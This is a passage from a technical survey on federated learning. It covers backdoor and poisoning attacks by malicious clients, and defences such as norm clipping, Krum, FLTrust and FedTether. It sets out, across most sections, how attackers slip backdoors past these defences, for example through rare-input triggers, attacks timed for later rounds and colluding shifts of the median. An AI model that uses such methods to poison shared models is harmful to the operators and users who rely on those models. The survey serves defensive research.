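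With one attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all clients, a threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A threshold of 5 was too high to stop the attack. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so a threshold of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. The few longer ones may have come from people with unusual handwriting, but the study did not measure accuracy separately for those people.

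Even without a defence, the backdoor became less successful when attackers made up less than 1% of clients. It was also harder to plant when it covered the handwriting of more people, partly because honest clients then had more examples that contradicted it.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) repeated the digit test and added CIFAR-10 in *RoFL*, a study of how to enforce such limits on encrypted updates. They split the CIFAR-10 data among 100 clients with α = 0.9, and 40 clients took part in each round. The backdoors again used common inputs: sevens from 30 people, and green cars that the attacker wanted the model to classify as birds. The models started at 88% accuracy on digits and 80% on CIFAR-10.

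Without clipping, an attacker who took part in a single round could plant either backdoor. Clipping with a threshold of 4 for digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 prevented this. An attacker who took part in every round kept backdoor success above 95% on digits and 80% on CIFAR-10 without clipping. The next table shows how the threshold affected this attack.

| Threshold | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
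| Too tight | 0.1 | 1 | Honest training slows down |
| Suitable | 1 | 5 | Backdoor fails, with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy |
| Too loose | 10 | 30 | Backdoor succeeds |
| 1.5 times the median length | 0.24 to 0.86 | 1.96 to 2.81 | Backdoor fails, and training is not slowed |

A good threshold depends on the training settings as well as the data. Sun and colleagues trained on the same digits with a learning rate ten times higher, which probably explains why the updates from their honest clients were longer and a threshold of 3 worked.

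The median-based threshold adjusts to such differences. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median because a threshold at the median itself would affect half of all updates. The multiplier still needs tuning. Backdoor attacks already had considerable success at a multiplier of 15, while attacks meant to ruin accuracy became effective only at about 30, so a threshold that protects accuracy can still be too loose to prevent a backdoor.

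Clipping also became less effective as the number of attackers grew. With the threshold at 1.5 times the median, the digit backdoor almost always failed with up to two attackers among 30 clients, but succeeded more than half the time with eight. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor had little success with up to two attackers among 40 clients, but its success rate passed 50% with 20. Attackers who only mislabelled their training data had a success rate at least 60% as high as those who crafted their updates. Clipping therefore removes much of the advantage of crafting an update, but attackers who control many clients can still implant a backdoor.

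### Backdoors on rare inputs

Norm clipping relies on honest clients to outweigh an attacker's remaining influence, which they cannot do if none of them has examples of the inputs that the backdoor uses. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested backdoors on inputs that are easy to recognise but almost absent from the training data. One backdoor made an image classifier label aircraft in Southwest Airlines colours as trucks.

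The CIFAR-10 test used 200 clients with α = 0.5. Ten clients took part in each round, and the attacker joined every tenth round. Norm clipping with a threshold of 2 and the geometric median each slowed the backdoor but did not stop it. Across five image and text tasks, backdoors succeeded when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. They were still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the rare examples with correct labels, and weakened as that share rose to 90%.

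Lycklama and colleagues compared backdoor attacks on common and rare inputs under the same limit of 1.5 times the median. With one attacker in every round, the attack's success rate on common inputs stayed below 10% throughout training, but on rare inputs it reached 50% after 75 rounds for digits and 500 rounds for CIFAR-10. A single attack failed in both cases.

Without a limit, a single attack could plant either kind of backdoor. Honest training removed the common kind within a few rounds, but the rare kind remained in the digit model for at least 200 rounds. This fits the rough model above, in which small contributions accumulate when the removal rate is low.

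Lycklama and colleagues conclude that limiting the length of updates cannot stop these attacks without also preventing the model from learning from less typical data. For example, if only one hospital has cases of a rare disease, the model can still learn about the disease from that hospital's clipped updates over many rounds, because no other client's data contradict them. The attacks work through the same process, and the length of an update does not show whether its rare examples are labeled correctly.

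A theorem by Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues suggests that the necessary change can be small. Suppose tiny changes to $m$ inputs, each no larger than $\varepsilon$, would be enough to make the model misclassify them. Then there is a backdoored model that misclassifies the unchanged inputs and differs only in the weights $W$ of one layer, with

$$\|W-W'\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt m}{\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ measures how distinct the layer's responses to the examples are. A model that small input changes can fool may therefore be a short distance from a backdoored one. However, the proof requires the responses to all examples to be linearly independent, so the layer needs at least as many units as there are examples. Few models trained on large datasets would meet this condition.

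### Attacks planned for later rounds

Clipping also depends on later rounds to remove what an attacker has added. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, tested attacks designed to account for honest clients' expected updates, so that later training is less likely to undo the backdoor.

Training lasted 2,000 rounds, and the server clipped every update. The attacker took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds among the first 500, or 50 in the test on Reddit posts. The table compares this attack with one that ignores later rounds. It shows average backdoor success after the last malicious update, in percent, over five runs.

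| Task | Attack ignores later rounds | Attack anticipates later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 1 | 47.6 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 59.4 | 80.6 |
| Next word in Reddit posts | 11.0 | 31.3 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 26.9 | 29.9 |

Planning ahead made the backdoor last much longer in three of the four tests, and ordinary accuracy did not differ significantly between the two attacks. The attack became weaker with more clients per round, and with more than 20 it needed more malicious rounds to succeed. It was also weaker when clients' data were more unequal, perhaps because the attacker used its own data to predict what the others would send.

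A later version of *RoFL* tested this attack on common inputs. It failed when the threshold was suitable, as did two other attacks adapted to clipping. The results probably differ because of the inputs. The CIFAR-10 backdoor of Wen and colleagues is triggered by a pattern added to the image, which honest clients never see. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pattern to their common inputs, backdoor success rose by more than 85 points on digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. The rarity of the input therefore seems to matter more than planning ahead, at least when the threshold is well chosen.

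### What exclusion costs

Wen and colleagues designed their attack only to get past norm clipping. Krum, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median stopped it, but the trimmed mean did not. Ordinary accuracy dropped noticeably with the rules that worked, and Wen and colleagues suggest this is a reason industry has been slow to adopt them. The drop is consistent with the losses that Karimireddy and colleagues measured for Krum and the median on unequal digits without an attacker.

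*Attack of the Tails* contains two tests of what happens to honest clients with rare data. In the first, ten honest clients and the attacker all had photographs of Southwest aircraft. Krum never selected an update from any of them. Multi-Krum accepted such updates only when several of the honest clients took part in the same round.

The second test split CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra photographs of aircraft from another airline, WOW, correctly labelled. Krum rejected the attacker but also this client, even though the clients' other images were IID, and the finished model recognised the WOW aircraft poorly. Without a defence, the model learned from the honest client, but the attacker's backdoor also worked. Both tests closely resemble the case of the rare-disease hospital. Neither included norm clipping, so they do not show how much of the honest client's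 contribution it would have preserved.

Krum does not reliably stop backdoors either. When attackers kept their updates close to the honest ones, Krum sometimes selected a malicious update and discarded every honest one, which made the backdoor stronger than it was with plain averaging.

#### Newer comparisons

The FLPoison benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests clipping and exclusion under the same seven attacks, which include label-flipping and several kinds of backdoor. The table shows its results on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, where four of the 20 clients are attackers and all 20 take part in every round. "Success" is the share of targeted inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker wants. All figures are percentages, and accuracy is measured under attack.

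| Rule | Accuracy, single step | Success, single step | Accuracy, five epochs | Success, five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 55.0 | 62.0 | 69.5 | 55.8 |
| Norm clipping | 74.7 | 52.6 | 70.1 | 58.3 |
| Geometric median | 75.8 | 38.9 | 75.0 | 57.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 69.5 | 54.0 | 74.3 | 59.2 |
| FLTrust | 65.9 | 45.9 | 71.5 | 45.1 |
| Krum | 44.6 | 9.4 | 55.2 | 10.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 52.0 | 8.8 | 71.9 | 8.2 |
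| DnC | 52.0 | 26.4 | 75.3 | 17.7 |
| FLAME | 51.6 | 17.7 | 68.9 | 20.3 |

In single-step training, norm clipping keeps accuracy almost 23 points higher than Multi-Krum but fails to prevent more than half of the targeted misclassifications. With five local epochs, Multi-Krum is more accurate than norm clipping and also prevents more of the misclassifications. FLAME, which filters updates before clipping them, stops most of the attacks, but Multi-Krum stops more in both types of training.

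Clipping does much worse here than in the two earlier studies, probably because the conditions are harder. Attackers make up 20% of the clients in every round, compared with about 3% in the tests where clipping worked. Several of the backdoors also use added patterns that never appear in honest clients' data. The clipping threshold may also have been too high. The coordinate-wise median fails too, although it stopped the attack by Wen and colleagues, which involved at most one attacker per round.

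Excluding suspicious updates also has limits when more clients are malicious. In the MNIST tests, 24 of the 50 clients were malicious. With non-IID data and five local epochs, the attack success rate was 54.6% with Multi-Krum, 40.3% with FLAME and 68.3% with norm clipping. It was only 13.8% with FLTrust, which benefited from clean data on the server. With IID data, the rate was only 6.3% with FLAME and 19.0% with Multi-Krum, so both rules were much less effective when the data were non-IID.

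These averages combine attacks of very different strength. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with five epochs, the average success rate across the defences was 78.8% for a simple backdoor with an added pattern, 34.7% for the rare-input backdoor, and 1.7% for another attack. A defence with a moderate average may therefore fail completely against one backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues recommend Krum and Multi-Krum against data poisoning. They score each defence by adding its accuracy, relative to accuracy without an attack, to the share of targeted inputs on which the attack fails. This gives the two measures about equal weight, so Krum can score well despite its low accuracy on unequal data. An operator whose users depend on that accuracy might reasonably choose another defence.

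*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer exclusion rule, RandEigen. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most, removes updates that lie far out along it, and repeats this until the variation settles. The method does not require an advance estimate of the variance of honest updates. In tests against ten attacks, including backdoors, it was effective with up to 20% malicious updates. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by at most 2%.

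Its guarantee limits the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean to

$$\|F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n)-\bar\Delta_S\|\le\beta\sqrt{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the honest variance in the direction where it is largest. The factor $\beta$ does not grow with the number of parameters, whereas the corresponding factor for the medians and the trimmed mean grows with its square root. The proof covers attackers who make up less than one twelfth of the clients.

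This guarantee does not protect an honest client with rare data. Suppose nine honest hospitals send the same update and a tenth sends one at distance $R$ from theirs. Dropping the tenth moves the mean by $0.1R$, and $\sqrt\lambda$ is $0.3R$, so the server could ignore the tenth hospital and still satisfy the bound with $\beta=1/3$.

Lee and colleagues also note that an attack might succeed without biasing any single step very much, and they exclude such attacks from the scope of their defence. Slow backdoors on rare inputs are attacks of this kind, so the result against ten other attacks may not apply to these backdoors.

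### What added noise contributes

A server can add random noise to the aggregate after clipping. Sun and colleagues found that this helped against the digit backdoor when the clipping threshold was 5, which was too loose to stop the attack by itself. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly. The paper gives the noise level of 0.025 as a variance in one place and as a standard deviation in another. The noise would be about six times larger if 0.025 is the variance, so the result is hard to use as a guide to how much noise to add.

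Noise probably works because it disturbs the whole model, while honest clients repair only the parts that matter for their own data. They restore the model's ability to read ordinary digits in every round, but only the attacker restores the backdoor. If so, noise, unlike clipping, makes a backdoor fade faster even when no honest client has examples that contradict it.

In the *FLAME* tests on network traffic, adding noise alone stopped the backdoor only at levels that badly reduced ordinary accuracy. FLPoison includes another defence, CRFL, which clips the model's parameters and adds noise to certify that an attack of limited strength cannot change a prediction. Averaged over all four CIFAR-10 settings, CRFL had 53.9% accuracy and 63.4% attack success, compared with 70.8% and 54.5% for norm clipping. The noise did not help in that comparison, although the two methods also differ in what they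 clip.

Adding noise can also reduce the model's accuracy on rare data held by honest clients. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues added noise in the test where ten honest clients held correctly labelled photographs of Southwest aircraft. The noise stopped the backdoor but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a whole. As the noise increased, accuracy fell more on the Southwest aircraft than on ordinary CIFAR-10 aircraft or on the test set overall.

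## How the choice of reference affects the defence

Norm clipping measures each update's distance from zero, centered clipping its distance from the previous aggregate, FedTether its distance from the median of the current updates, and FLTrust its angle to an update the server computes on its own data. The ideal reference would be the mean of the honest clients' updates, which the server does not know.

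For any reference $v$, the average squared distance of the honest updates from it is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|\Delta_i-v\|^2 = V+\|\bar\Delta-v\|^2 ,$$

where $S$ is the group of honest clients, $\bar\Delta$ their mean and $V$ their variance. A better reference reduces only the second term. When clients hold similar data, $V$ is small, and a good reference lies close to every honest update. When their data differ a lot, $V$ dominates. If it is four times the squared length of the honest mean, moving the reference from zero to the exact honest mean lowers the average squared distance by only 20%.

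A reference that suits most honest clients can also be worse for an unusual one. In the five-update example, the average squared distance from the honest updates to zero is 1.88, and to the median, (1, 0), it is 1.38. But the update from D, the client with rare data, is farther from the median (a distance of 2.24) than from zero (a distance of 2).

The references also differ in what attackers can know about them and do to them:

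| Reference | Can attackers predict it? | Can their updates move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Yes | No |
| Previous aggregate | Yes, from the models the server sends out | Yes, in the round before |
| Median of current updates | Roughly, if they can estimate the honest updates | Yes, especially if several act together |
| Server's own update | Roughly, if they have similar data | Only indirectly, by damaging the model that the server trains |

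### Zero

If the server uses zero as its estimate of the honest clients' mean update, its error equals the length of that mean, which shrinks as training converges. If each honest client sends a single gradient, the mean is exactly zero at the point that minimises their average loss. With non-IID data, the individual gradients can still be long at that point, so the server may keep clipping honest clients even though its reference is exactly right.

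If the reference is zero, attackers cannot move it, but they can still send updates of the maximum permitted length in any direction. The defence therefore depends on the threshold that sets this length.

Limiting the length of updates can add protection even when the server also checks their direction. Cao and colleagues tested a variant of FLTrust that shortens updates longer than the server's own but does not lengthen shorter ones. On non-IID handwritten digits, with 20 attackers among 100 clients, it reached 94% accuracy under every attack, compared with 94% to 95% for the full method. Lengthening short updates, which could help stealthy attackers, therefore brought almost no benefit. With no length adjustment, a backdoor attack in which the attackers enlarged their updates a hundredfold reduced accuracy to 6%.

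### The previous aggregate

The previous aggregate is a good reference if the honest mean changes slowly, which is why centered clipping uses momentum. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) shows that centered clipping's success in earlier tests also depended on an assumption about the attackers.

Attacks such as ALIE start from the current honest mean and add a harmful shift. The difference between such an update and the previous aggregate is the honest change since the last round plus the shift. Clipping shortens both, so the attackers use some of their permitted distance on a change that helps the model. If they start from the previous aggregate, they can use all of that distance for the shift, and the server does not clip their update. They can work out the previous aggregate from the models they receive each round if they know or can guess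 the learning rate.

Clipping also treats two updates at the same distance from the reference identically, even if one points towards the honest mean and the other away from it. Attackers can therefore push in the same direction every round, so that small shifts add up. To test how much this matters, Özfatura and colleagues reversed the direction of ALIE's shift every round. The shifts no longer added up, and a model trained with the trimmed mean converged normally.

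Momentum makes a stealthy shift easier to detect, but it also helps attackers keep shifting updates in the same direction. The average cosine similarity between ALIE's shifts in consecutive rounds was 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 with a momentum of 0.99.

#### How far the reference can drift

An attack in one round weakens the defence in the next, because the displaced aggregate becomes the next reference. Suppose a share δ of the clients are attackers, their updates always lie at the clipping radius τ from the reference in the same direction, and the honest mean does not change. If every honest update is within the radius, the aggregate's error grows over the rounds from $\delta\tau$ to $\delta\tau/(1-\delta)$, the same limit that repeated clipping steps reach within one round. With 20% attackers, the error grows from 0.20τ to 0.25τ.

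The error can be much larger if most honest updates lie beyond the radius, as they may with non-IID data. Their clipped differences point in many directions and largely cancel, so the honest clients pull the reference back only weakly. If these directions are otherwise unrelated, the error $e$ settles where

$$\frac{e}{\sqrt{V+e^2}}=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

With 20% attackers, $e$ is about $0.26\sqrt V$, and the radius no longer affects it. A smaller radius then slows the drift but does not reduce its final size.

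#### Accuracy under the attack

Özfatura and colleagues tested the attack with 25 clients, five of them malicious. The attackers knew the honest clients' updates but not which defence the server used. The non-IID split used a Dirichlet α of 1, which is milder than in many of the tests described so far. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, with a momentum of 0.99 and a clipping radius of 1.

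| Attack | Centered clipping, IID | Centered clipping, non-IID | Geometric median, IID | Geometric median, non-IID | Trimmed mean, IID | Trimmed mean, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the reference | 48.9 | 26.4 | 52.6 | 32.5 | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| ALIE | 84.6 | 60.8 | 72.3 | 37.2 | 82.9 | 56.0 |
| Inner product, scale 0.2 | 85.8 | 83.8 | 67.9 | 70.7 | 83.9 | 75.7 |
| Label-flipping | 85.5 | 83.0 | 85.9 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 69.2 |

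Centered clipping is the best of the three rules under ALIE and the worst under the attack aimed at its reference. Özfatura and colleagues report that it loses nearly 35 percentage points of accuracy to this attack with IID data. With non-IID data, its accuracy is 57 points lower than under label-flipping, so the loss is probably at least that large. The attack also hurts the other two rules, which do not use the previous aggregate, so its consistent direction is part of why it works.

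Fewer attackers could also lower the accuracy of centered clipping when the data was non-IID. One attacker among the 25 clients barely affected accuracy with IID data (85.1%) but lowered it to 75.2% with non-IID data. Three attackers lowered it to 65.9% with IID data and 37.0% with non-IID data. The effect also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, accuracy with non-IID data stayed at 97.7% even with five attackers.

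A filter that preferred updates pointing in a similar direction to the previous aggregate would have favoured the attackers. In the IID test with the same settings, the average cosine similarity to that reference was 0.27 for the malicious updates and 0.04 for the honest ones.

A smaller radius did not solve the problem either. With a radius of 0.1 and strong momentum, training on non-IID CIFAR-10 data failed even without attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues had found that the radius made little difference, but the CIFAR-10 tests behind that finding did not include this combination of settings.

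#### Changing the reference within a round

Özfatura and colleagues propose sequential centered clipping, which makes the reference harder to predict. The server ranks clients by how closely their updates match the direction of the previous aggregate and divides the ranking into three parts. It forms each group by drawing one client at random from each part. It then averages the first group's updates, clips the average to limit its distance from the reference, and uses the result as the reference for the next group.

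They report that the new rule improved accuracy under every attack they tried, with both IID and non-IID data. With a momentum of 0.9, accuracy came close to the level without attackers. The improvement was less reliable against ALIE, because its updates can end up in different parts of the ranking and several attackers may then enter the same group.

Another risk of averaging before clipping is that a very long update can dominate its group's average, and clipping preserves the direction of that average. With 25 clients there are nine groups, and five attackers with similar updates would probably end up in five different ones. If each sent a very long update, they would dominate five of the nine averages. The tests did not include such attacks, so it is unclear how well the repair handles them.

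### The median of the current updates

The median of the clients' updates does not depend on earlier rounds, so an attack cannot carry over from one reference to the next. No single client can move the median far if the other clients' updates are similar. But with non-IID data, the median can be far from the mean of the honest clients' updates, and clients with rare data then look like outliers.

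Coordinated attackers can shift the median without sending extreme values. If they all send values on the same side of the honest median, the median of all values moves to a different honest client's value. With a share δ of attackers, it can move from the 0.5 quantile of the honest values up to the $1/(2(1-\delta))$ quantile. The table shows this shift in standard deviations, assuming the honest values are normally distributed.

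| Attackers | Honest percentile at the new median | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 63 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 71 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 83 | 0.97 |

If the attackers do this for every parameter, the median moves by the same multiple of $\sqrt V$, the typical distance between an honest client's update and the honest mean. The attackers can therefore move the median farther when clients' data vary more.

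Results from Cao and colleagues fit this pattern. They used an attack designed for the median and the trimmed mean, with 20% of clients acting as attackers. When the server used the median as its aggregate, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 94% to 87% with IID data and from 94% to 57% with non-IID data. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, it fell from 75% to 25%. If the server used the median only as a reference, the attack would affect the model less directly, because the displaced median would not become the model's next step.

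#### Damage inside FedTether's dead zone

Al-Masri's argument that an attacker inside FedTether's dead zone can do only limited harm covers one attacker acting alone.

When the other clients are all about equally far from the median, the dead zone extends to about 1.6 times their distance. With ten equally weighted clients, a lone attacker at the edge of the dead zone can therefore add at most 0.16 times that distance to the average in one round. This is the same kind of limit as in clipping, and it grows when honest clients differ more.

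However, the limit applies to a single round. An attacker can repeat the shift in the same direction over many rounds, just as a slow backdoor gets past norm clipping. FedTether also weights clients by the number of examples they report. If nine honest clients have 1,000 examples each and the attacker claims 9,000, the attacker gets half of the total weight while staying inside the dead zone. Even with only one attacker, the argument therefore holds only if clients report honestly or the reported counts are capped.

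Colluding attackers can also shift the median and make honest clients look anomalous. Suppose seven honest clients train a single parameter and send updates of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, while every attacker sends 2. All clients have the same number of examples, and FedTether uses Al-Masri's fixed settings. The mean of the honest updates is 0.

| Attackers | Median | Plain averaging | FedTether |
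|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.44 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.54 |

With three attackers, the honest clients that sent −3 and −2 lose almost all their weight, and the one that sent −1 loses about half. The attackers keep all of theirs. FedTether's error is then more than twice that of plain averaging, although no attacker sent a value outside the honest range. Even a single attacker does more harm than its own weight accounts for, because it shifts the median enough to reduce the weight of the client that sent −3.

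Considering only a single parameter exaggerates this effect. In a large model, honest clients differ in many directions, and few of them would lie directly opposite the attackers. The risk is probably greatest when the differences follow a few clear patterns, as with two groups of hospitals that treat different patients. Al-Masri did not test coordinated attackers, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

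### The server's own update

Attackers cannot move FLTrust's reference by outnumbering honest clients, but they can move it by poisoning the server's data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen if an insider tampers with the data or the server collects them from the internet. They suggest that employees could produce and label the few examples needed.

How far the aggregate can go wrong depends on how good the server's update is. Let $u$ be the update that unlimited representative data would give, and $\Delta_0$ the server's actual update. Cao and colleagues prove that, however many clients are malicious, FLTrust's aggregate $F$ satisfies

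$$\|F-u\|\le 3\,\|\Delta_0-u\|+2\,\|u\| .$$

Near the end of training $u$ is close to zero, so the error is at most about three times the server's own error. Earlier in training the guarantee is weak, because an error of $2\|u\|$ is enough to reverse the step. The convergence theorem also assumes that the server and all clients draw their data from the same distribution, so it does not cover non-IID data. Its error bound grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of parameters to server examples, so it is large for a neural network with 100 server examples.

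#### Size and bias of the server's data

Cao and colleagues varied the number of server examples from 50 to 500 on non-IID handwritten digits and found only slight improvements beyond 100. A model trained on 100 server examples alone reached 79% accuracy, compared with 95% for FLTrust without an attack. The server's data can therefore be useful for judging the directions of clients' updates even when there are far too few examples to train a good model.

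The mix of classes mattered more than the number of examples. In the next test, Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class. The table gives accuracy in percent on non-IID data, without an attack and under an attack optimised against FLTrust.

| Share from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
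| 10% (balanced) | 82 | 80 | 95 | 94 |
| 40% | 82 | 73 | 94 | 92 |
| 60% | 79 | 32 | 92 | 87 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 89 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

A biased reference can go unnoticed until an attack begins. When 60% of the server's CIFAR-10 examples came from one class, accuracy was only three points below normal without an attack but fell to 32% during an attack. This is probably because honest clients with other classes get lower scores, which leaves attackers with a larger share of the total weight.

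Cao and colleagues also tested FLTrust without its rule that excludes updates pointing away from the server's. Accuracy on the digits fell to 72% without an attack and to 10% or less under every attack. In this variant, the updates that the rule would have excluded received negative weights, which reversed them, so the result does not show that exclusion is better than a small weight.

#### When clients' data differ from the server's

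In *KeTS*, Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) found that even a balanced server dataset can be a poor reference. They tested FLTrust on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 20% of them attackers, and a Dirichlet α of 0.5. Its accuracy was low, which they attribute to some honest clients' data differing so much from the server's that FLTrust treated their updates as outliers. Under the Min-Max attack, FLTrust needed more than 2,000 server examples, over three times as many as a client had, to match the accuracy of their own method, KeTS.

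Misjudged clients may be only part of the explanation. FLTrust rescales every update to the length of the server's own update, which depends on how many training steps the server takes. Each client had about 600 examples and trained in batches of 200, so it took three steps per pass through its data. A server with FLTrust's default of 100 examples would take only one, and its shorter update would slow down training. More server data would then help partly by making the updates longer. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the server and the clients each took one step per round, so this problem did not arise.

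KeTS avoids a shared reference by comparing each client's update with the same client's previous one. This does not penalise a client for having unusual data, but it can miss an attacker who behaves consistently. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method would classify label-flipping clients as honest.

A later comparison, *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also found that FLTrust did worse with unequal data. In its test on CIFAR-10, 30% of clients sent Gaussian noise. Accuracy was 65.2% with IID data and 42.7% at α = 0.1, compared with 81.5% and 74.0% without attackers. At α = 0.1, however, 79% of the server's 382 examples came from one class, so the test does not separate the effect of unequal client data from that of a badly biased reference. The loss with IID data is surprising, because random noise in such a large model is almost at a right angle to the server's update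 and FLTrust should give it very little weight.

#### Keeping data from an earlier training stage

A server that has already trained a model centrally may have suitable clean data. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained an image model to recognise ten kinds of sketches, then fine-tuned its last layer with ten clients with non-IID data. The server kept 1,000 images from the first stage, 100 per class, as its reference data for FLTrust. The attackers trained on images with a backdoor pattern but otherwise followed the protocol. The table shows the results after 50 rounds, in percent.

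| Malicious clients | Their weight, plain averaging | Their weight, FLTrust | Backdoor success, plain averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34.3 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50.1 | 26.6 | 31.3 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 54.7 | 50.2 |

In this experiment, FLTrust gave all ten clients a positive score in every round, averaging about 0.4 for honest clients and 0.2 for malicious ones. It therefore excluded no one and worked entirely by rescaling updates. Backdoor success fell much more than the attackers' weight did, and Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that making all updates the same length also contributed.

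The server had 1,000 images and each client trained on an average of 1,231, so the mismatch in training steps that may have affected the *KeTS* test was small here. But with half of the clients malicious, the backdoor was still growing slowly, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds. The attackers did not adapt to FLTrust, and each setting was run only once.

Perifanis and Pavlidis found that FLTrust matched plain averaging at about 97.6% accuracy when there were no attackers. They tested on images from the same source as the server's reference data. The clients' own sketches were harder, because they were chosen for having the highest loss under the original model. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether FLTrust preserved what the model could learn from the clients' unusual sketches.

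## Evidence at production scale and with encrypted updates

Tests of defences typically use no more than 100 clients, make a fifth or more of them attackers and include every client in every round. A service that runs on phones can have hundreds of millions of clients, and its server picks only a small sample of them for each round. Encryption may also hide the individual updates from the server. Such a service probably has a smaller share of attackers, but its server has less information for finding them.

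### Realistic numbers of attackers

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual tests assume attackers control far too large a share of clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 per phone, that would cost more than $6 billion, and even 0.01% of the clients would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to break into the phones' operating systems and avoid detection.

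They base their own limits on surveys and discussions among experts:

| | Usual tests | Phones and other devices | Companies and hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 50–100 | 1,000 to 10 billion | 2–100 |
| Clients in each round | All | A small fraction | All |
| Attackers who craft updates | 20–50% | Up to 0.01% | Unlikely |
| Attackers who only alter their data | Rarely tested | Up to 0.1% | Possible |

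The simulations divided FEMNIST's handwritten characters among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10's photographs among 1,000, and the Purchase shopping records among 5,000. The server selected 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for each of the other two. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks with realistic shares of attackers lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The loss also stayed below one point in most settings when 1% of clients were attackers.

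Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend simple defences such as norm clipping. Clipping avoids Multi-Krum's pairwise comparisons, which become expensive in rounds of up to 5,000 clients, and it cost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack:

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack, percent |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging, norm clipping, trimmed mean | 86.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 |
| Geometric median | 84.6 |
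| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2 |
| Krum | 46.9 |

Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean may perform better here than they would in practice, because both rules, as the paper defines them, use the number of attackers in the current round, which a real server does not know. The trimmed mean therefore removes nothing in rounds without attackers.

Limiting the number of examples per client also helps against attackers who can only alter their data, because they make their updates longer by training on more mislabelled examples. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, such attacks had a negligible effect even with plain averaging, as long as attackers made up at most 1% of clients and had at most 1,000 times the average number of examples.

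#### Plain averaging

The paper also concludes that plain averaging reaches high accuracy at realistic shares of attackers, but its figures conflict. When 0.01% of clients craft malicious updates, accuracy on FEMNIST falls from 83.4% to 73.4% according to the introduction, but by about two points according to a later section.

A more serious problem is that both figures use the model's best accuracy at any point in training. The attack on plain averaging sends an enormous update, which stops all further learning as soon as the server selects one attacker. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% attackers, the server selects an attacker about once in 200 rounds, so the chance of this happening within the 500 rounds of training is about 92%. The best accuracy then comes from before the attack. An operator could return to an earlier copy of the model, but plain averaging did not withstand the attack.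 Norm clipping would limit the damage from the same update.

#### Challenges to the assumptions

Small attacks can add up over a longer training run. In a 5,000-round test with 0.1% of clients crafting updates, accuracy fell by up to five points with norm clipping but did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. That share of clients is ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for crafted updates, but the result still weakens their claim that clipping protects as well as rules that require more computation.

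The study covers only attacks on accuracy. Lycklama and colleagues accept that attackers are rare but found that slow backdoors on rare inputs can get past a length limit. They estimate that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of clients to take part often enough. *Attack of the Tails* reported successful backdoors with 0.5% to 1% of clients. Both figures are above the realistic range in the table but much closer to it than the 20% to 50% used in the usual tests.

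The cost estimate also depends on the service being able to keep out fake clients. If one person could register thousands of them without buying phones, controlling a large share of clients would cost much less. Shejwalkar and colleagues respond that such a service should fix its registration before using federated learning.

They consider crafted updates unlikely among companies and hospitals because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software, but they did not simulate such an attack. In Malkani's heart-disease federation of four hospitals, a single compromised hospital would be 25% of the clients, so tests with a large share of attackers remain relevant there.

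All these attack figures come from simulations. Shejwalkar and colleagues used public datasets because the data behind real services are proprietary. The 2023 Gboard study describes a live service, but its results concern clipping for privacy, not resistance to attacks.

### Rounds with a majority of attackers

When the server samples clients, attackers can by chance form the majority in a round even if they are a minority of the population. A rule that relies on an honest majority may then keep the malicious updates and discard the honest ones. The table shows how often attackers would make up more than half of a round in a large population.

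| Attackers in the population | 4 clients per round | 10 clients per round | 50 clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 round in 270 | 1 in 6,800 | Practically never |
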